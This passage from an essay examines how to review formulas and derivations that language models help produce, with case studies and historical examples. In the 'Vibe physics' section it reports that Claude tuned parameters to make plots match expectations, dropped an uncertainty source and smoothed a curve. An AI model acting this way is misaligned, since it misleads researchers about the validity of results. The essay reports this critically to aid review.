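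The expert found the refinement of the iterative method hard to interpret in detail. It combines smoothing along filaments of matter, a correction for small structures carried by large flows, a second-order term from perturbation theory and several other adjustments. Each comes from a recognizable idea, but there is no theory of why they should work in this combination.

Language models' explanations of their own decisions carry some information. In the experiments of *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models tried to predict a model's behaviour with and without its explanation. Explanations from every model tested improved the predictions, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and those from the best models corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that models have no access to the internal processes that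 generate their outputs and that asking for an explanation may change the decision.

The search selects an evolved formula for its score, so even an accurate account of why a model proposed a term would not establish why the term raised the score. In MadEvolve, seven models contributed changes across the four runs, so the model that writes the report may be explaining changes that other models proposed.

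### The case for evolved algorithms

Li and colleagues know about most of these problems. They describe the evolved algorithms as a patchwork of ideas that lacks the clarity of good human work, but they still make a reasonable case for the algorithms.

The team mainly compares its algorithm with neural networks, which often have millions of constants. An algorithm with ten is much less able to overfit one simulation, and the team found no sign of overfitting on the nine others. These came from the same set and used the same cosmological constants, so they are good evidence that the gain was not luck, but little evidence that it would hold in a different universe or a real survey. The team acknowledges that real data will need much more work.

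The improvement on the iterative method, from 0.933 to 0.959, is only 2.8%, but it removes 39% of the distance to a perfect score. Small algorithms can do well too. In another task, recovering parts of a radio map lost to interference, an algorithm with nine constants raised the correlation from 0.743 to 0.971. Later versions with up to 64 constants reached only 0.973, so a user could keep the shorter one with almost no loss in correlation.

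The team's strongest argument is that people can take ideas from an algorithm without accepting all of it. For example, the algorithm evolved from the standard method combines several versions of the reconstructed density, giving most weight at each scale to those that correlate best with the target. The expert considered this step new to reconstruction and could see why it should work. A researcher can test it without the smoothing that corrects for distortions that are not there. Li and colleagues also found that the generated reports, despite their faults, helped them see more quickly which changes deserved attention.

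### How to read a formula step by step

1. Write the program out as equations and list every number in it, including those that the optimizer never adjusted, such as the 30 Mpc/h limit. Trace what each constant multiplies instead of relying on its name.

2. Remove each term in turn, refit the remaining constants and repeat the test. Refitting matters because another term may be able to do the same work. Take the pendulum formula T0(1 + 0.0624θ² + 0.0039θ⁴), which matches the exact periods at 30° and 60°. Deleting the θ⁴ term and leaving the rest alone gives a mean squared error of 0.11 squared percentage points. After refitting, the coefficient of θ² rises to 0.0665 and the error drops to 0.0037. So within this range θ² can do nearly all the work of θ⁴. That doesn't make the θ⁴ term false, since at 150° it adds 0.18 to the ratio. It means these data cannot establish whether the term belongs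 there.

Influence scores skip the refitting. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* compared them with two versions that refit and found no significant difference in prediction error on any of six datasets. Skipping the refitting is therefore a sensible way to save time during a search, but someone who wants to know whether a term is necessary should refit. Overlapping terms, such as I2, δ² and s², should also be removed in pairs, because each may look unnecessary while the others remain.

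3. Fit the constants separately to different datasets and compare the values. A constant that scatters widely is one that the data do not determine, often because two terms overlap. A constant that drifts steadily with the conditions suggests a missing term, as when the pendulum's fitted coefficient rose with the angle of the measurement. For MadEvolve, this would mean refitting the ten constants on each of the nine test simulations. A good score on all nine shows that one set of values works, but other sets might work equally well.

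4. Compare the constants with their theoretical values, as in an attempted derivation, but fix only one at a time and refit the others. If the score hardly changes, keep the theoretical value, which leaves one fewer constant to justify. In the tumour formula, 0.04776 is 20% above the theoretical α of 0.0398, and the whole excess comes from the missing d² term.

5. Turn each claim in the explanation into a test. A claim about what the code does needs only a careful reading of the code. A claim that a term corrects for some effect implies that the term should stop helping when the effect is absent, so test it on data without the effect. As a control, ask the language model to explain a losing candidate, or the winner with one sign reversed, without telling it which is which. If it justifies these just as confidently, its explanation of the winner is worth little.

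6. If a claim concerns the world and not just the formula, look for an experiment that could contradict it. The influence-guided method produced such a claim from data on human cells. While copying a gene, the enzyme RNA polymerase II often pauses. In a formula for the strength of these pauses, terms linked to methylation, a chemical tag on DNA, had a negative overall effect, so the researchers proposed that methylation suppresses pausing. They treated cells with a drug that removes the tags, and pauses became both more frequent and stronger in two biological replicates.

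The experiment is much better evidence than the formula alone. The negative effect appeared in only seven of ten search runs on the original data and six of ten on a second replicate, close to the five expected if the sign were random. The formula's estimate of methylation was also based partly on indirect signals. The experiment supports the direction of the effect, though the drug, a leukaemia treatment, may also change cells in other ways. The experiment does not test the formula's other terms or the sizes of its coefficients.

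## What human reviewers can and cannot verify

Programs can score a formula, test its limiting cases and check the steps of a formal proof, but a person has to decide whether the score was worth optimizing and whether an assumption fits the real system. The table lists the four questions a reviewer has to answer about a refinement, in the order to ask them.

| Order | Question | Who should answer it |
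|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the score measure what matters? | The person who will use the predictions, with someone who knows how the data came about |
| 2 | Are the assumptions acceptable? | A specialist in the base theory, with an experimenter who knows the real system |
| 3 | Are the steps of the derivation sound? | A theorist who took no part in the search, with a proof checker where possible |
| 4 | Does each underived term have a plausible cause? | A specialist in the phenomenon who has not yet read the model's explanation |

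The score is the first thing to check, because a bad one makes the rest of the work pointless. The referee who suspected that ERA's benchmark rewarded removing real biological differences relied on knowledge of cells and patients that was not in the code.

It makes sense to check a derivation's assumptions before its steps, because the assumptions are shorter and rejecting one can make checking the steps unnecessary. In the Lean 4 proposal described earlier, the scientist reads the assumptions and conclusions, and the program checks the steps. Most derivations are not written in a formal language, so a theorist has to check them line by line.

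The specialist should judge the cause of a term last, because a derived term already has an explanation. For other terms, the specialist should write down possible causes before reading the language model's account, which could otherwise make one cause seem obvious. The judgment about cause is the weakest of the four, since an expert can often think of a cause for a false term too. MadEvolve's expert rejected one explanation only because the simulations lacked the distortion it mentioned.

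People can leave routine requirements, such as signs and limits, largely to programs. Experts agreed with the SciLaws-Bench judge on 92% of these.

### A proof that physicists could check

Spheres packed more and more tightly eventually lock in place, even without forming a regular pattern. Physicists call this jamming. At the jamming point, many spheres almost touch. The density of pairs separated by a small gap h grows as h^(−α) when h shrinks, and the share of contacts carrying a weak force F falls as F^w.

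In 2014 Giorgio Parisi, Francesco Zamponi and three colleagues calculated these exponents for spheres in a space with infinitely many dimensions, where the theory becomes simpler. Three numbers determine them, which the team found by solving equations numerically:

a = 0.29213, b = 0.70787, c = 0.41574.

The team showed that b = (1 + c)/2. They also saw that a + b = 1 to every digit they computed, but could not prove it.

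The sum matters because α = a/b and w = (c − a)/(b − c). If a + b = 1, then a = 1 − b and c = 2b − 1, so w = (3b − 2)/(1 − b) and 2 + w = b/(1 − b). It follows that

α = (1 − b)/b = 1/(2 + w).

Matthieu Wyart and colleagues had separately derived this relation from the mechanical stability of the packing. *Fractal free energy landscapes in structural glasses* (2014) notes that the calculated values, α = 0.41269 and w = 0.42311, satisfy it to numerical precision. A proof that a + b = 1 would show that the two theories must agree.

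The relation had some analytical support before 2026. *Universality of the SAT-UNSAT (jamming) threshold in non-convex continuous constraint satisfaction problems* (2017) contains an argument for it in a related class of problems, based on matching two approximate solutions. But nobody had proved it directly from the equations that define the exponents.

Parisi and Zamponi (2026) worked with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 to obtain the proof in *A proof of an identity for the critical exponents of jamming*. Over 40 prompts, they first asked for a numerical study of the equations and a program to solve them precisely, and asked for a proof only at the end. They report that Opus 4.7 essentially derived the proof by itself.

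The proof uses two functions of a variable t. The function p is positive everywhere, because it comes from a probability, and its equation contains a. The function f goes from 1 at one end to 0 at the other and has its own equation. The central idea is to multiply the equation for p by f(1 − f) and integrate over all t. After substituting the equation for f, most of the terms cancel, which leaves

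c(D − 2N) = (1 − a − b)K.

K, N and D are the integrals of pf(1 − f), pf²(1 − f) and p(f′)², where f′ is the slope of f. The 2014 theory already required the packed state to be only just stable, which implies D = 2N. The left side is then zero, so a + b = 1 unless K is zero.

K is positive if f stays between 0 and 1, since p is positive and f(1 − f) is then never negative. But the equation for f also has solutions that become negative. The proof excludes them by using a larger equation from which f comes. This equation resembles one for the spread of an advantageous gene, and its solutions stay between 0 and 1 if they start there.

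Parisi and Zamponi pointed out inconsistencies in an early version, and the model corrected them. They then edited the model's draft, cutting parts they found obscure and unnecessary, and published the whole conversation. In Physics World's *AI model helps physics Nobel laureate out of a decade-old mathematical jam*, Zamponi describes the first version as essentially correct but with minor mathematical errors, and credits the AI with the "core intuition". The physicists had been looking for a deeper connection between the two functions and missed the simple route. According to the Lithuanian news site Lrytas, Zamponi thinks a pure mathematician who works with such equations could probably have found it too.

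This proof was unusually easy to review because the reviewers had helped write the original equations, knew the answer to several digits, and could follow the algebra line by line. Even so, a numerical check of the central identity requires a careful choice of c. At the physical value of c both sides are zero, so an identity with the wrong factor in front of K would also pass. The identity should also hold at other values of c, where the two sides need not be zero, so a test there is much more informative.

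The proof assumes several things, including that the full solution exists and that the approximation used near jamming is valid. Numerical work supports both assumptions, but nobody has proved them rigorously. The result also applies only to the infinite-dimensional theory, and the proof does not explain why very similar exponents are observed in real packings. Still, any specialist can now check a derivation of an equality that had rested mainly on numerical agreement.

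### A calculation adjusted to look right

Review is harder when a long calculation ends in a plot. In *Vibe physics*, Matthew Schwartz (2026), a professor at Harvard, describes supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a problem in particle physics. He gave only text prompts and edited no files. He chose a problem he was confident he could solve himself, which was to correct the predicted distribution of the C-parameter at a point where the standard approximations fail. The C-parameter describes the shape of the spray of particles from a collision between an electron and a positron.

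After three days, Claude had completed 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft that looked professional, with plots that matched expectations. Schwartz read the draft and questioned details, including a term with ln 3 that seemed out of place. He found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of looking for the errors.

A later plot had an uncertainty band that looked just as he would have hoped. But Claude had left out a required source of uncertainty because its effect seemed too large, and had then smoothed the curve. When he asked Claude to verify certain formulas, it produced documents with coefficients that were not in the paper. The draft also asserted, without a derivation, that an effect was linear. When he asked Claude to start from scratch, the effect turned out to be quadratic.

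The most serious error was in the central formula, on which all the later results depended. Claude had copied it unchanged from a different physical system. The formula looked natural, and Schwartz did not notice the problem right away. He took hours to confirm the error, but Claude corrected it after a single prompt.

Each standard check in the field exposed other errors. One tests that a prediction does not depend on an arbitrary scale introduced during the calculation. Another expands the new formula to see whether it reproduces known simpler results. Claude could carry out a check in about five minutes but did not know which ones to run.

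Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check the calculations. Agreement among all three models was a good sign, but he still found terms that all three had missed. The corrected plot looks similar to the one Claude had adjusted, so nobody could have told from the plots alone which result was correct.

This is one physicist's account of a 2025 model, published on the website of Anthropic, which makes Claude. It is better evidence for the errors, which he describes in detail, than for his estimate that the model made his research ten times faster. He considers the final paper a valuable contribution, so his account is not a case against using such models.

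Both projects had an expected result that a model could work towards. A reader can check each line of the jamming proof without regard to its conclusion, but cannot tell from a finished curve which parameters somebody changed. For a calculation, a reviewer should therefore ask for the code, the source of every number and a plot made before any adjustment.

Missing steps can take even longer to deal with than wrong ones. *Solving a Research Problem in Mathematical Statistics with AI Assistance* (Dobriban, 2025) describes using GPT-5 Pro to find the best possible accuracy for estimating a probability density when a small disturbance of size ε has shifted the data. In one simple case, earlier work without AI had bounded the part of the squared error due to the disturbance between ε^(4/3) and ε^(2/3), up to constant factors. GPT-5 Pro's suggestions led to a proof that the correct rate is ε^(4/5).

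The new rate had to lie between the old limits, which provided a quick check. Proving the rate took a few weeks, because the model gave some incorrect references and skipped details that sometimes took days to fill in. Dobriban checked each answer himself and explained any mistakes to the model. He estimates the work could have taken several months without the model.

### Whether the result answers the question

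A result can pass a check for errors and still be of little use. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this with two unpublished papers on AI. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each paper, along with six days, $3,000 in language model credit and additional computing credit. The researchers behind the original papers then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

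The reviewers rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but had made little progress on the questions. One agent was supposed to find a way to detect when a model's input data have changed. It tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. He had spent months on the same question, so he could see how little of it the agent had covered.

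The agents could also use AI reviewers, which found many of the same faults. But the AI reviews mixed the serious faults with many minor ones, and the agents added caveats when they should have changed their approach. The agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds. Since both papers were poor, this does not show whether the tool would recommend accepting a good one.

The study by Kirgis and colleagues is small, and its reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The reviewers also had their own preferred approaches to the questions. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had nearly all the same failures. The study covered open-ended AI research, so its results do not show how often a refined formula would fail. But they do support asking someone who has worked on the specific problem to judge whether a formula solves it.

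### How humans and models revise a theory

A reviewer may also need to judge an explanation that a language model has rewritten after a failed prediction. Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, compared how 13 senior social scientists, 60 doctoral students and 25 language models handled this.

The task was to predict which features of academic papers, such as field or the estimated share of female authors, best indicate whether a paper discusses racial or gender inequality. The procedure had four steps.

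1. For each topic, participants chose the five most predictive features out of 13, and the direction of each effect. They also chose three of the 78 possible pairs of features whose combination would matter.
2. They wrote a theory to explain their choices.
3. They saw the results of a statistical analysis of about 80,000 papers for race and 95,000 for gender.
4. They could then revise their theory or keep it.

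For single features, accuracy was the number of correct choices with the right direction minus the number of correct choices with the wrong direction, all divided by five. Prediction error was 1 minus accuracy. The team measured revision by converting each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists from before and after.

| | Humans | Language models |
|---|---|---|
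| Average revision | 0.102 | 0.145 |
| Increase in revision per unit of prediction error | 0.105 | 0.015 |
| 95% confidence interval for the increase | 0.069 to 0.142 | −0.047 to 0.077 |

Humans revised their theories more when their predictions had been worse. Each additional missed feature raises the error by 0.2 and is associated with 0.021 more revision, about a fifth of the human average. The models changed their texts more than humans did overall, but the corresponding increase for them was only 0.003, and the data are consistent with no relation between error and revision.

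When a model produces a rewrite after a failed test, the safer way to review it is to identify which assumption the failure contradicts and check whether that assumption has changed. A reviewer should not treat the thoroughness of the rewrite as a sign that it accounts for the failure.

The measure captures how much a text changed, not whether it improved. Li and colleagues preregistered the study, but not this analysis. They tested only one subject and describe the study as a single case. Their correlations do not establish causation. The human participants may also have put in less effort than they would on their own research, although they typically spent more than two hours on the survey.

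### Cost, fluent text and shared blind spots

Reviewing material written by a language model takes far longer than producing it. A model can write a derivation in minutes, but Schwartz needed hours to check one formula, and the experts in the study by Kirgis and colleagues needed days to review a paper. Zamponi worries that a large volume of poor research written with language models will strain peer review.

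Review that takes little effort is also unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted. NeurIPS does not expect its reviewers to verify every line, so acceptance is weak evidence that a derivation is correct.

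Fluent, elaborate text can also influence reviewers. In the theory-building study, two professors and GPT-5.5 rated theories without knowing who had written them, and preferred those from language models, which were more than twice as long as the human ones. GPT-5.5's ratings largely agreed with the professors' and were higher for longer theories, although length had no clear relation to the accuracy of the predictions.

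The preference had some basis, because the models predicted better than the average human on two of the four tasks and about equally well on the others. But a theory's length and detail were a poor guide to how well it predicted. A simple precaution is to give reviewers only the formula, its assumptions and its predictions, in a fixed format, and withhold the explanation until they have written their judgment.

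Several reviewers can make the same mistake. In the theory-building study, one of the strongest effects came from the combination of publication in a social science journal and the share of female authors. Most participants who chose this pair got the direction of its effect wrong, including all who chose it for gender, so a majority vote would have confirmed the mistake.

Language models make especially similar predictions. On single features related to race, the average human scored 0.411 and the average model 0.416. Combining the predictions within each group raised the human score to 0.584 but the models' score to only 0.475, because the humans' predictions varied more and so more of their errors cancelled out.

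The same applies to checking a derivation. Suppose each reviewer misses a given error 20% of the time. If the misses are independent, three reviewers will all miss it 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. But if one error in ten fools every reviewer of the same type, a panel of such reviewers will miss at least 10% of errors, however large it is. Adding a person with different training therefore helps more than adding another similar model.

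Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett (2024) argue in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* that scientists who rely on AI may believe they understand a phenomenon more deeply than they do. These scientists may also believe they are exploring every hypothesis when they are considering only those that suit the tools, and may wrongly assume that the tools' output reflects no particular point of view.

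All three illusions could affect a reviewer judging a refined formula. The reviewer may recognise every symbol and mistake this for knowing why the formula works. They may also overlook that the search covers only the forms the language model proposes, and that the score reflects somebody's choice of what to reward.

Messeri and Crockett make an argument but do not measure how often this happens. Long before language models existed, scientists also relied on results they could not derive. But a reviewer can test for the first illusion by predicting the formula's behavior before running it. For example, someone who understands the pendulum correction θ²/16 should know at once that halving the angle cuts the correction to a quarter and that lengthening the rod doesn't change it.

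### Rederiving the result independently

A reviewer reading a derivation can easily accept each step because it leads to the next. A stronger check is to give someone else the assumptions and the question, and have them derive the result without seeing the original steps or, if possible, the answer. For the pendulum, they could use conservation of energy to find the coefficient of θ⁴. If they get 11/3072 without having seen it, an unrelated mistake is very unlikely to be the reason.

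If the two derivations give different results, comparing them line by line shows where they first differ, which is often quicker than searching one derivation for an unknown error. The difference may also come from an assumption that one person did not write down.

Anthropic (2026) describes a case in which models did the second derivation. Physicists had calculated certain quantities by hand for small numbers of gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified the results and guessed a formula for any number of gluons. Another system built on GPT-5.2 then independently derived the same formula and produced a proof after about 12 hours. The formula also satisfied two known relations, which is valuable evidence because the guess and the proof came from closely related models that could share a misunderstanding.

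Models can also find errors that human readers overlook. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini*, Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2026) had a model write a review, criticise its own findings and revise them. The model found a fatal flaw that the first human readers of a cryptography preprint had missed. The preprint's definition required perfect consistency, but its construction provided only statistical consistency, which is weaker. Many of the researchers work at Google, which makes Gemini. They chose to report successful cases, so the example does not show how often such reviews miss errors or raise false alarms.

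### Testing the reviewers with planted errors

If a reviewer finds nothing wrong, the derivation may be sound or the reviewer may have missed an error. Deliberately planting errors helps to distinguish these possibilities.

1. Someone outside the review makes copies of the derivation, puts known errors into some of them and leaves at least one unchanged.
2. The reviewers know that some copies may contain planted errors, but not which copies, how many errors or where.
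3. They check the copies under the same conditions and time limit as a normal review.
4. The organiser counts the planted errors they found, the ones they missed and the sound steps they wrongly rejected.

The planted errors should resemble those that language models make. In the pendulum series, for example, a wrong sign could change the θ⁴ coefficient from 27/3072 − 16/3072 = 11/3072 to 27/3072 + 16/3072 = 43/3072. A reviewer could catch this by calculating the period at 60°, where the incorrect series gives 1.085 T0 and the exact value is 1.073 T0.

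A model could also give a formula that is correct for a different system, which is the kind of error Schwartz was slow to notice. For example, the small-swing period of a uniform solid rod hanging from one end is 2π√(2L/(3g)). This formula has the right units and depends on length and gravity in the right way, but it is wrong for a small weight on a weightless rod.

The results also give a rough estimate of how many real errors remain. Suppose a reviewer finds six of eight planted errors and three real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewer has found about three quarters of them, so there were probably 3/0.75 = 4 in total and one remains. With only eight planted errors, the reviewer's true success rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 97%, which would mean between three and nine real errors in total. Real errors are often harder to find than planted ones,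 in which case the estimate is too low.

The copy without planted errors shows whether a reviewer can recognise sound work. A reviewer who rejects everything will appear to catch every planted error, as the AI reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues might have done. If a reviewer catches algebra mistakes but accepts a false assumption, the organiser should have someone else check the assumptions.

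## Deciding what an underived formula may be used for

A formula can pass all the earlier tests and still have no derivation. Some scientists regard such a formula as only a summary of the data, while others think that success on new predictions is all the support it needs.

### The case for each view

Max Planck took the stricter view, even of his own work. In October 1900 he found a formula for the radiation from a hot body by fitting it to measurements, and derived it that December. In his Nobel lecture, *The Genesis and Present State of Development of the Quantum Theory* (1920), he said that a formula found by such fitting would have only "a strictly limited value", even if it were absolutely accurate.

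The best argument for this view is that countless formulas can match any finite set of measurements and then disagree elsewhere, so the fit gives no reason to prefer one under untested conditions. A derivation provides a reason because it connects the formula to all the evidence for the underlying theory, most of which comes from other experiments. The pendulum series, for instance, relies on conservation of energy, which physicists have tested in many other systems.

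Defenders of prediction can reply that the basic laws of a theory often have no derivation either. Nobody in Newton's time could derive the law of gravitation from a deeper theory, and physicists accepted it because its predictions came true. Derivations can also mislead. Before October 1900, Planck had a thermodynamic argument for an older radiation formula, Wien's law, which he believed held at all wavelengths. Measurements at long wavelengths then contradicted the law, and he had to give up one step of his argument.

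A formula can deserve trust without a derivation, as the law of gravitation did after it passed tests on moons, comets, tides and falling bodies. But a new refinement has usually passed tests in only one kind of experiment, so it does not yet deserve the same trust.

The best argument for relying on prediction is that a wrong formula will seldom give a precise, correct answer about something its author did not know. A user who only needs accurate numbers may also gain little from a derivation. However, several formulas can be equally successful. In October 1900, Planck named three rival formulas and claimed only that his own fitted the published data as well as the best of them.

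Both sides can accept a formula with a good record for use within its tested range, but they disagree about using it in untested conditions. Three famous formulas that scientists first used without a derivation offer some evidence on this question.

### Balmer's formula

Hydrogen gas gives off light only at certain wavelengths, known as spectral lines. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, proposed the formula

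λ = 3645.6 × m²/(m² − 4),

where λ is the wavelength in units of 10⁻¹⁰ metres and m is a whole number from 3 upwards. The table compares it with measurements that the web page *Balmer’s formula* copies from his paper. The first four are Anders Ångström's.

| m | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6562.1 | 6562.1 |
| 4 | 4860.8 | 4860.7 |
| 5 | 4340.0 | 4340.1 |
| 6 | 4101.3 | 4101.2 |
| 7 | 3969.7 | 3969 |
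| 8 | 3888.6 | 3887 and 3887.5 |
| 9 | 3835.0 | 3834 |
| 10 | 3797.5 | 3795 |
| 11 | 3770.2 | 3767.5 and 3769 |

According to MacTutor, an online archive on the history of mathematics, Balmer at first knew only the first four lines and calculated the fifth himself. A colleague, Eduard Hagenbach, then told him that others had already measured more lines. The formula came within 0.1% of all five further lines with its constant unchanged.

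The order of events matters here, and the evidence for it is Balmer's own account. The opening sentence of his *Note on the Spectral Lines of Hydrogen* mentions the ultraviolet measurements as data he used, so someone who read only that sentence would think he had fitted all nine lines.

The derivation came from Niels Bohr in 1913. Balmer's formula is the same as

1/λ = R(1/2² − 1/m²),

where R is 4 divided by 3645.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or 1.097 × 10⁷ per metre. Bohr assumed that the electron in a hydrogen atom can have only the energies −A/n², where n is a whole number. When the electron drops from level m to level 2, the atom emits light whose frequency is the energy difference divided by Planck's constant. The formula follows at once.

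Bohr could also calculate the constant from the electron's mass and charge and Planck's constant. He got 3.1 × 10¹⁵ per second for the speed of light times R, while the spectrum gives 3.29 × 10¹⁵. The 6% gap was within the uncertainty of the values he had to use.

Balmer died in 1898 and never saw this, but his formula was useful in the meantime. Other physicists followed his example and found similar formulas for further series of hydrogen lines, according to the Linda Hall Library. For example, replacing 2² with 3² gives a series in the infrared.

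### Planck's radiation law

Planck's formula for the intensity E at wavelength λ and temperature T is

E = Cλ⁻⁵/(e^(c/λT) − 1),

where C and c are constants. Wien's law is the same without the −1. For visible light of 0.5 micrometres from a body at 1,500 kelvin, c/λT is about 19.2 and the two formulas differ by only 5 parts in a billion. At 50 micrometres, c/λT is 0.192 and Wien's law gives only 17% of Planck's value. Tests on visible light could never have shown which was right.

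Planck found the formula by joining two limits. He worked with the energy U and entropy S of a small electrical oscillator, and with the quantity −1/(d²S/dU²). The measurements implied that this quantity was proportional to U when the energy was small and to U² when it was large. He simply added the two:

−1/(d²S/dU²) = (εU + U²)/k,

where ε and k do not depend on U. Thermodynamics requires dS/dU = 1/T, so one integration gives 1/T = (k/ε) ln(1 + ε/U). Solving for U gives

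U = ε/(e^(ε/kT) − 1),

and an earlier theorem of Wien's requires ε to be proportional to the frequency. Planck presented the result on 19 October. Within a week, Heinrich Rubens and Ferdinand Kurlbaum had reported measurements at very long wavelengths that confirmed it.

On 14 December he presented a derivation. He assumed that N oscillators share P equal portions of energy, each of size ε, and counted the ways to distribute them. The number is

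(N + P − 1)!/((N − 1)! P!).

Taking the entropy as k times the logarithm of this number gives the expression he had guessed in October.

The portions of energy had no other support in 1900. Planck had in effect found an assumption that produced a formula he already trusted, which is the risk described earlier for derivations written by language models. His case differed because the constants also had a meaning outside the formula. From k he calculated the charge of the electron as 4.69 × 10⁻¹⁰ electrostatic units. Ernest Rutherford and Hans Geiger later got 4.65 × 10⁻¹⁰ by counting alpha particles, a difference of less than 1%.

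Planck credited others with settling the matter, rather than his own derivation. They had used his constant to explain different phenomena, such as how solids store heat. He said that if the portions of energy had been fictional, his derivation would have been an empty play on formulas. Historians warn that his later recollections are not always reliable, but the dates and the calculation of the constants are in his papers of 1900.

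### The Titius–Bode rule

Johann Titius in 1766 and Johann Bode in 1772 published a rule for the distances of the planets from the Sun. With the Earth's distance as 1, it reads

distance = 0.4 + 0.3k, where k = 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on.

| Body | k | Rule | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0 | 0.4 | 0.387 | +3% |
| Venus | 1 | 0.7 | 0.723 | −3% |
| Earth | 2 | 1.0 | 1.000 | 0% |
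| Mars | 4 | 1.6 | 1.524 | +5% |
| Ceres (found 1801) | 8 | 2.8 | 2.77 | +1% |
| Jupiter | 16 | 5.2 | 5.20 | 0% |
| Saturn | 32 | 10.0 | 9.58 | +4% |
| Uranus (found 1781) | 64 | 19.6 | 19.22 | +2% |
| Neptune (found 1846) | 128 | 38.8 | 30.07 | +29% |

The rule attracted little attention until William Herschel discovered Uranus close to the next distance in the series. Bode then urged astronomers to look for a planet in the gap at 2.8. Astronomers organised a joint search in 1800, and Ceres was found in the gap the following year. Most astronomers then accepted the rule, until Neptune proved to be far closer to the Sun than it allowed. Pluto, found in 1930, lies within 2% of 38.8, so a defender could save the rule by skipping Neptune. That would be a second exception. Mercury is already one, because its k is set to 0, whereas halving the value for Venus would give 0.5 and a distance of 0.55.

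Nobody has found a solid theoretical explanation for the Titius-Bode rule. Simulations suggest that stable planetary systems tend to have roughly regular spacing, so the rule may have some physical basis, but not one that explains the numbers 0.4, 0.3 and 2.

### What could have separated these cases at the time

None of the three had a derivation at first, and all three predicted something new. Other differences were visible without hindsight.

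| | Balmer, 1885 | Planck, October 1900 | Titius–Bode, 1772 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted numbers | 1 | 2 | 3, and an exception for Mercury |
| Fit to the known data | within 0.003% | as good as the best rivals | up to 5% off |
| New data, same constants | five lines within 0.1% | long wavelengths confirmed | two bodies within 2%, then one 29% off |

The clearest warning was the size of the errors compared with the accuracy of the measurements. Balmer's formula missed Ångström's values by much less than 0.1%, which is about how much different observers' values for hydrogen's red line varied. The Titius–Bode rule missed Mars's relative distance by 5%. Astronomers could calculate that distance to three digits by applying Kepler's law to the planet's period of 1.881 years (1.881^(2/3) = 1.524), so the rule was wrong as an exact law from the start.

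Astronomers could also have tested the rule on Jupiter's four large moons, known since Galileo. Under the rule, each gap between neighbours is twice the one before, except that the first two gaps are equal. If the innermost moon's distance from Jupiter is 1, the others are at 1.592, 2.539 and 4.467. The gaps are therefore 0.592, 0.947 and 1.928. The second gap is 1.6 times the first, but the rule allows only a ratio of 1 or 2, whatever constants one chooses.

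The rule's two successes were less impressive than they looked. Suppose the missing body was equally likely, on a logarithmic scale, to be anywhere between Mars and Jupiter, and the next planet anywhere from 1.5 to 3 times as far out as Saturn. If an error of up to 5% counts as a hit, the chance of a lucky hit is about 8% for the missing body and 14% for the next planet. Both would happen by luck about once in 85 times.

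A similar calculation for Balmer's five further lines puts the odds of a chance match at about 1 in 30,000. It assumes that each line could lie anywhere up to halfway to its neighbours and counts errors of up to 3 units as hits. Both figures overstate the evidence, because many rough rules would do better than chance. But someone who tries dozens of number patterns could well find a 1-in-85 match by luck and would be unlikely to find a 1-in-30,000 match.

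These three cases are hand-picked, so they can't show how often underived formulas succeed. Historians remember Balmer's formula because it worked, and nobody keeps a list of the formulas that failed and were forgotten.

### New facts, overfitting and laws that describe

Philosophers of science have turned such comparisons into general tests. In a 1970 essay, Imre Lakatos called a change to a theory progressive if it predicts new facts, some of which observers then confirm, and degenerating if it only explains facts that people already knew.

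Astronomy has an example of each. When Uranus strayed from its calculated path, Urbain Le Verrier added an unseen planet to the theory, and astronomers in Berlin found Neptune by following his calculations. When the Titius–Bode rule failed for Neptune, Mary Blagg replaced the factor 2 with 1.7275 in 1913 and added a correction curve drawn from the data. Her version puts Neptune at 30.13, which is almost exactly right, but Neptune's distance was already in the data she used to draw the curve. Astronomers later found six more bodies in the systems she had studied. Four shared positions with bodies she already knew, so only Pluto and a moon of Uranus tested her formula, which missed each by about 6%.

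For a formula from an automated search, this means asking what each new term implies beyond the data that the search scored. The fourth-order turbulence formula did well by this standard because it kept simulations stable, a property the search had not scored. Lakatos also thought scientists should not settle for a patchwork of unconnected changes, even if each predicts something new. That objection applies to evolved algorithms such as MadEvolve's, which combine many separate adjustments.

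Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober asked in 2004 why a theory should get more credit for predicting a fact than for accommodating one that was used to build it. They answered that a scientist who has seen all the data may have overfitted her theory to the noise, and successful predictions are evidence against this. But if her method is known to guard against overfitting, her theory may deserve more trust than a rival's because it uses more data.

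An automated search can leave a complete record of its method, so a reviewer with the logs can check how well it guarded against overfitting. Without the logs, only testing the formula's predictions on new data can show whether it is overfitted. Balmer could say which spectral lines he knew about when he devised his formula, but a user can seldom say which measurements a language model saw in training. The safest test data are therefore measurements that nobody had published when the developers trained the model.

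In *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983), Nancy Cartwright defended formulas of a kind Planck thought had limited value. She called them phenomenological laws because they describe what particular systems do. In her view, fundamental laws explain a great deal but are strictly true only of simplified models. To apply them to a real system, physicists have to add approximations and corrections. When they choose these to reach an answer they already know, as they often do, the derivation supports the formula less than it seems to.

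Cartwright's argument favours a fitted formula when the real system differs from the textbook one, as a pendulum slowed by air does. But the laws she had in mind had usually held up through long use by experimenters and engineers, who knew where they failed. A formula newly produced by a search has no such record, so its user must test where it holds and where it fails.

### The machine scientist and its reviewers

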